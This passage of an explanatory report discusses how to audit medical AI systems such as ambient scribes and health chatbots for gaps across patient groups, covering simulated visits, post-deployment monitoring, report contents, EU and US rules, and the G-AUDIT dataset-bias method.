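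A benchmark can also fail to match a system's intended users. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) tested Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot, on 330 HealthBench questions about sexual and reproductive health. It couldn't answer 86 of them, partly because some referred to places outside its knowledge base, such as Egypt and Germany. Failing to answer questions about those places reveals little about how well it serves people in India.

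### What simulated visits can show

When a group is missing from the recordings, testers can write a script and hire actors, or have a language model play the patient. *SIM-UT* (2026) uses simulated users to test three health chatbots on WhatsApp, including ones in South Africa and India. Some of these users describe their medicines vaguely or ask for things the chatbot wasn't built to do. These tests pose no risk to patients and can include situations too rare to appear in a small sample of real visits.

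Simulation also lets testers change one thing at a time. If two actors read the same script in different accents and only one of the resulting notes is wrong, differences in illness can't explain the error. Real visits seldom allow such a clean comparison.

*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used a small simulation to test whether two commercial scribes carried an interpreter's mistakes into the notes. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted out five visits as the patient, clinician and interpreter, and the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes.

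| Interpreter's mistakes | In scribe A's notes | In scribe B's notes |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 (55%) | 12 (60%) |
| 10 in conveying the patient's words | 8 | 10 |
| 10 in conveying the clinician's words | 3 | 2 |

The totals depend partly on how the researchers counted. In one visit, the clinician asked about black stools and bright red blood, but the interpreter asked only about the blood. Both notes said the patient had denied having black stools. The researchers counted this as a mistake carried into the note. A stricter definition that excluded such cases would give totals of 45% and 55%.

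An accurate note can also hide a mistake. In another visit, the clinician told the patient to take a painkiller every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both scribes wrote six, so the study counted this as a success. A real patient would have gone home with the wrong instructions, and the note would not have shown the error.

The other large simulation, published by Ashok Reddy and colleagues in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026, compared AI scribes with people. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes the design. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on a 50-point scale without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case. The largest difference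 was for a patient with back pain, where the human notes scored 43.8 and the AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). Across all the cases, the AI notes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale.

The Hospitalist adds that two of the cases included non-English accents, one had background noise and one had a speaker in a medical mask. The difference between human and AI notes was wider with noise and with the mask. But each case also involved a different medical problem, so the study can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the case. Recording each script with and without noise would have separated the two.

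The study has two other limits for anyone choosing a scribe. Contracts prevented the researchers from reporting results for individual products, and they scored unedited notes, but doctors are supposed to correct a draft before signing it.

### Why simulation can't show how often failures occur

Like a group's sensitivity, the failure rate in a population is an average weighted by how common each kind of visit is.

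A simulation can estimate the failure rate for one kind of visit if the actors behave like real patients, but its designers choose the mix of visits. Suppose a scribe makes a serious error in 30% of visits with an interpreter and 5% of others. If half the test visits have an interpreter, the overall failure rate will be 17.5%. In the Stanford emergency department, where 21% of visits needed an interpreter, it would be about 10%. In a clinic where 2% of visits need one, it would be 5.5%.

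Likewise, the interpreter study's 55% is the share of scripted mistakes that reached the notes, not the share of notes with a mistake. To estimate that second share, a hospital would also need to know how often its interpreters make each kind of mistake.

Realistic patients don't solve this problem. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) has 1,200 artificial patients, whose profiles clinicians rated 4.91 out of 5 for realism. But the designers set the mix of patients and deliberately included extra complicated cases, so the mix doesn't match any real population.

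A failure in a simulation is therefore more informative than a success. One dangerous note shows that a scribe needs fixing. But if a scribe handled five scripted visits without error, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, even if the five were a random sample of visits. Designers also can't script a problem they don't know about, and they are least likely to know about the problems of people who rarely see a doctor.

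### Monitoring after deployment

Once a system is in use, its operator can check how it performs on real cases. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, and that it automatically monitors those conversations for possible factual errors. In June 2026, the company said the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months.

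With so many messages, sampling error is negligible, but the figure covers only people who use ChatGPT, and it can change when those people change. Suppose 1,000 people use a system equally often. It gives wrong answers 5% of the time to 800 of them and 30% of the time to the other 200, so the overall error rate is 10%. If half of those 200 stop using it, the rate falls to 7.8%. If all of them stop, it falls to 5%, although the system is no better. Users leaving probably doesn't explain a fall as large as 71% in two months, but an overall rate can't show which groups benefited. OpenAI's announcement gives no results by age, sex, language or country.

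Outside researchers can sometimes get that information by asking users to donate their records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. A language model rated 21% to 26% of these as high-risk, depending on the country. In Nigeria, the figure was 27.7% for women and 10.0% for men. Differences in what women and men asked about may explain part of that gap, since 11% of the women's health conversations there were about a child or other dependant, compared with 1% of the men's.

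Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest donation as a model for monitoring chatbots without the company's help. Donation gives outsiders a view they otherwise lack, but the study used a convenience sample of active users who did paid online tasks. In India and Pakistan, the sample was mostly young and male. The researchers don't treat their results as national estimates.

Monitoring of scribes has the same sampling problem. Medical Economics describes a pilot in which 31 doctors produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. Reviewers checked 356 of the notes and found no significant errors in 94.7% of those. This is better evidence about everyday use than five acted visits, but it covers only the visits those doctors chose to record. The same article describes a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers, whose list of open questions includes which patients scribes exclude or disadvantage.

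A clinic could start to answer that question by comparing its scribe's logs with its appointment list. It could also ask patients who declined the scribe and doctors who stopped using it why they did so. Neither step would reach people who never made an appointment.

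## Reporting an audit and what rules require

A clinic can find out which visits its audit missed by comparing its scribe's logs with its appointment list, but readers will know only if the clinic includes this in its report.

### What a report should contain

Readers can judge whether a gap is likely to hold beyond the dataset if the report gives:

- The target population, described closely enough for someone else to count it ("all adults who visited the clinic from January to March", not "patients").
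- The unit of analysis, and the number of people as well as records in each group. Ferracane and Konam gave group sizes only in utterances, which made it hard to see how few conversations some of their results rested on.
- The number of records with no group on file, and the system's score on them.
- The known exclusions, ideally in a participant flow diagram for each group.
- Each gap before and after adjustment, with its margin of error and the variables used.
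- A range for how far selection could have moved the gap, and the assumption behind that range.
- Any groups, scores or exclusions that the auditors chose after seeing the results.

Hospitals may have to withhold very small counts to protect patients' privacy. "Fewer than 10" is still more useful than leaving the group out.

### One result, two statements

In this invented example, a clinic checks whether its scribe's draft notes contain all the doctor's instructions. On the appointment list, half of each group's visits are follow-ups and half are for new problems.

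| | Prefer English | Prefer another language |
|---|---|---|
| Visits on the appointment list | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded visits | 1,800 | 200 |
| People in the recorded visits | 1,200 | 150 |
| Complete notes, follow-ups | 855 of 900 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Complete notes, new problems | 765 of 900 (85%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Complete notes, all recorded visits | 90% | 87% |

A poor report might state:

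> We tested the scribe on 2,000 real visits. We found no significant difference by language (90% and 87%, p = 0.23), so the scribe works equally well for all patients.

The figures are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A better report would state:

> This audit covers all 10,500 adult visits to the clinic from January to March. Doctors recorded 1,800 visits (1,200 people) of the 8,000 by patients who prefer English, and 200 visits (150 people) of the 2,000 by patients who prefer another language. Notes were complete for 90% of the first group's recorded visits and 87% of the second's, a gap of 3 points (95% interval: −2 to 8). The other 500 visits were by patients with no preferred language on file. Doctors recorded 100 of them (90 people), and 80% of those notes were complete. We don't know how many patients declined recording. Follow-ups made up 80% of the second group's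 recorded visits but half of its appointments. Weighting the recorded visits to match the appointment list widens the gap to 7.5 points (0 to 15). Doctors may also have favored or avoided recording visits that suit the scribe. If, in the second group, they were between half and twice as likely to record those visits as others of the same type, the gap would be between 0 and 19 points, before sampling error. We can't conclude that the scribe works equally well for both groups. The audit doesn't cover people who never visited the clinic.

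The second version also shows that half of the smaller group's weighted score comes from only 40 visits for new problems, so the clinic would improve the estimate most by recording more such visits.

### Voluntary standards

The main standards and laws on medical AI recommend or require parts of this information. STANDING Together, an international project on health data, published 29 recommendations with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents them as prompts for inquiry rather than a checklist. According to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025), 18 cover how to document a dataset, including a plain-language summary. The rest cover how developers should use the data.

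Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to care keep underserved groups out of "real-world" datasets. They want dataset creators to disclose such limitations, and users to treat missing information about limitations as a limitation. They also note that one item in a dataset may represent a patient or an episode of care, which is a reason to report the number of each.

The TRIPOD+AI statement (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it name the target population, describe how representative their data are, show how participants moved through the study and report performance for key subgroups. They can comply even if their sample is unrepresentative, as long as they say so. The checklist suits a sepsis model better than an AI scribe, which doesn't predict anything about the patient.

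### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by setting requirements for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, these data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Where applicable, their statistical properties must suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must also state what they assume the data represent and identify gaps that prevent compliance.

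The article doesn't define "sufficiently", and the technical standards that should help developers comply are late. The Commission's summary of the article is stricter than the law, since it calls for data that are "representative, and free of errors" without qualification, but the summary has no legal force.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by product laws, including those on medical devices. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore start selling a diagnostic model to private hospitals in July 2028 and keep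 selling it unchanged without ever meeting Article 10.

The rules for medical devices may change again. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that parts of the Act can be limited. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* describes a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework for medical AI.

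One change in the 2026 regulation already helps auditors whose data lack patients' race or ethnicity. It lets both developers and users of AI systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if other data are not enough and they follow strict safeguards. But the regulation forbids them to give other parties access to the data, which could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor.

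### American guidance and law

In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly, including groups defined by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, reads the guidance as encouraging developers to validate their products "across representative populations".

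The guidance won't be binding even in its final form, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law. It probably still matters, because it describes what the FDA wants to see when a company applies to sell a device. The FDA placed the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, so the guidance was still a draft in October 2026.

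Many scribes may fall outside this guidance. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA can regulate software only if it legally counts as a device, and that Congress excluded software for administrative support and electronic patient records from that definition. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, but its discussion paper sets no rules.

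A different American rule applies to the organisations that use these tools. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, and in 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule explicitly extending the ban to "patient care decision tools". As issued, the 2024 rule gave hospitals and insurers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them.

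That duty wouldn't have singled out the cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, because the algorithm didn't use race. The general ban on discrimination could still apply to such a tool, but someone would first have to find the problem.

| | Is it binding? | Population | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| STANDING Together | No | The supplier's intended users and patients | A description of the data, and tests of their effect on different groups |
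| TRIPOD+AI | No | The target population named by the researchers | A description of how representative the data are |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People on whom the system is intended to be used | Data that are sufficiently representative |
| FDA draft guidance | No | Relevant groups within the device's intended use | Evidence that groups benefit similarly |
| Section 1557 rule, 2024 text | Yes, for federally funded health programmes | People those programmes serve | Efforts to find and reduce discrimination, with no test of the data |

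Three of the five depend on what the supplier intends. This lets a company with no data on children limit its product to adults, which is honest and protects children. But a scribe is intended for people who have appointments, so a dataset that represented every appointment perfectly could satisfy Article 10 without including anyone who can't get an appointment. A health service responsible for everyone in its area therefore can't rely on the supplier's compliance alone.

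### What manufacturers disclose

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for most devices it authorises. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined these summaries for 692 AI devices authorised from 1995 to 2023. Only 3.6% reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, 18.4% reported their age and 0.9% gave any socioeconomic information.

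These figures mean that a hospital usually can't compare a device's test population with its own patients without asking the manufacturer. They don't show that manufacturers tested their devices on unrepresentative patients, because the manufacturers may have given the FDA more information than the summaries include. The review predates the draft guidance, which may have improved disclosure since.

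### G-AUDIT

Even a manufacturer that discloses its patients' demographics may overlook other problems in its data. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA developed G-AUDIT to find some of these problems before anyone trains or tests a model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which extends *Data AUDIT* (2023) beyond images. G-AUDIT looks for shortcuts, which are patterns that let a model guess the right answer without recognising the disease. If one clinic photographs mostly cancers, for example, a model might learn to recognise that clinic's camera.

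The tool scores each attribute, A, such as age or camera type, on two measures:

- Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the correct label, Y. It is based on mutual information, MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- Detectability is how well a separate model can infer the attribute from the image, text or measurements.

Suppose half the images in a skin dataset show cancer, so H(Y) is 1 bit. If two cameras each took half the images, and cancers make up 80% of one camera's images and 20% of the other's, H(Y | A) is 0.72 bits and the mutual information is 0.28 bits. The tool then adjusts this figure for chance. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut, but an expert still has to decide whether it is a legitimate sign of disease.

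Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin images, after excluding any with missing attributes.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image height probably matter because they indicate which camera or clinic produced the image. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them.

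In clinical notes labelled for stigmatising language, medical specialty was more informative about the label than race or sex in two of three tasks. This doesn't rule out racial gaps, because about 95% of the paediatric patients in those notes were Black. In intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

The researchers estimated the possible damage by adding an artificial marker to the data, training models on that data and then reversing the marker's link with the label in the test data. AUC fell by up to about 0.2 when the marker's utility matched the levels they had found for real attributes. This is close to a worst case because the marker was always detectable and its link with the label was completely reversed.

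G-AUDIT can't detect people who are absent from the dataset. A low score, such as the zero for skin colour, could mean that cancers were equally common at every skin tone, or that nearly all the patients had similar skin tones. Mutual information can't exceed the attribute's entropy, so if only 1% of images showed dark skin, the mutual information would be at most 0.08 bits. If no images did, it would be zero, and the tool would report no risk from skin colour.

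The same limit applies to any tool that examines only the dataset. Suppose one hospital records every case in its area, while another misses all the mild cases in one group. If their areas have different mixes of illness, the two datasets could be identical, and G-AUDIT would give them the same scores.
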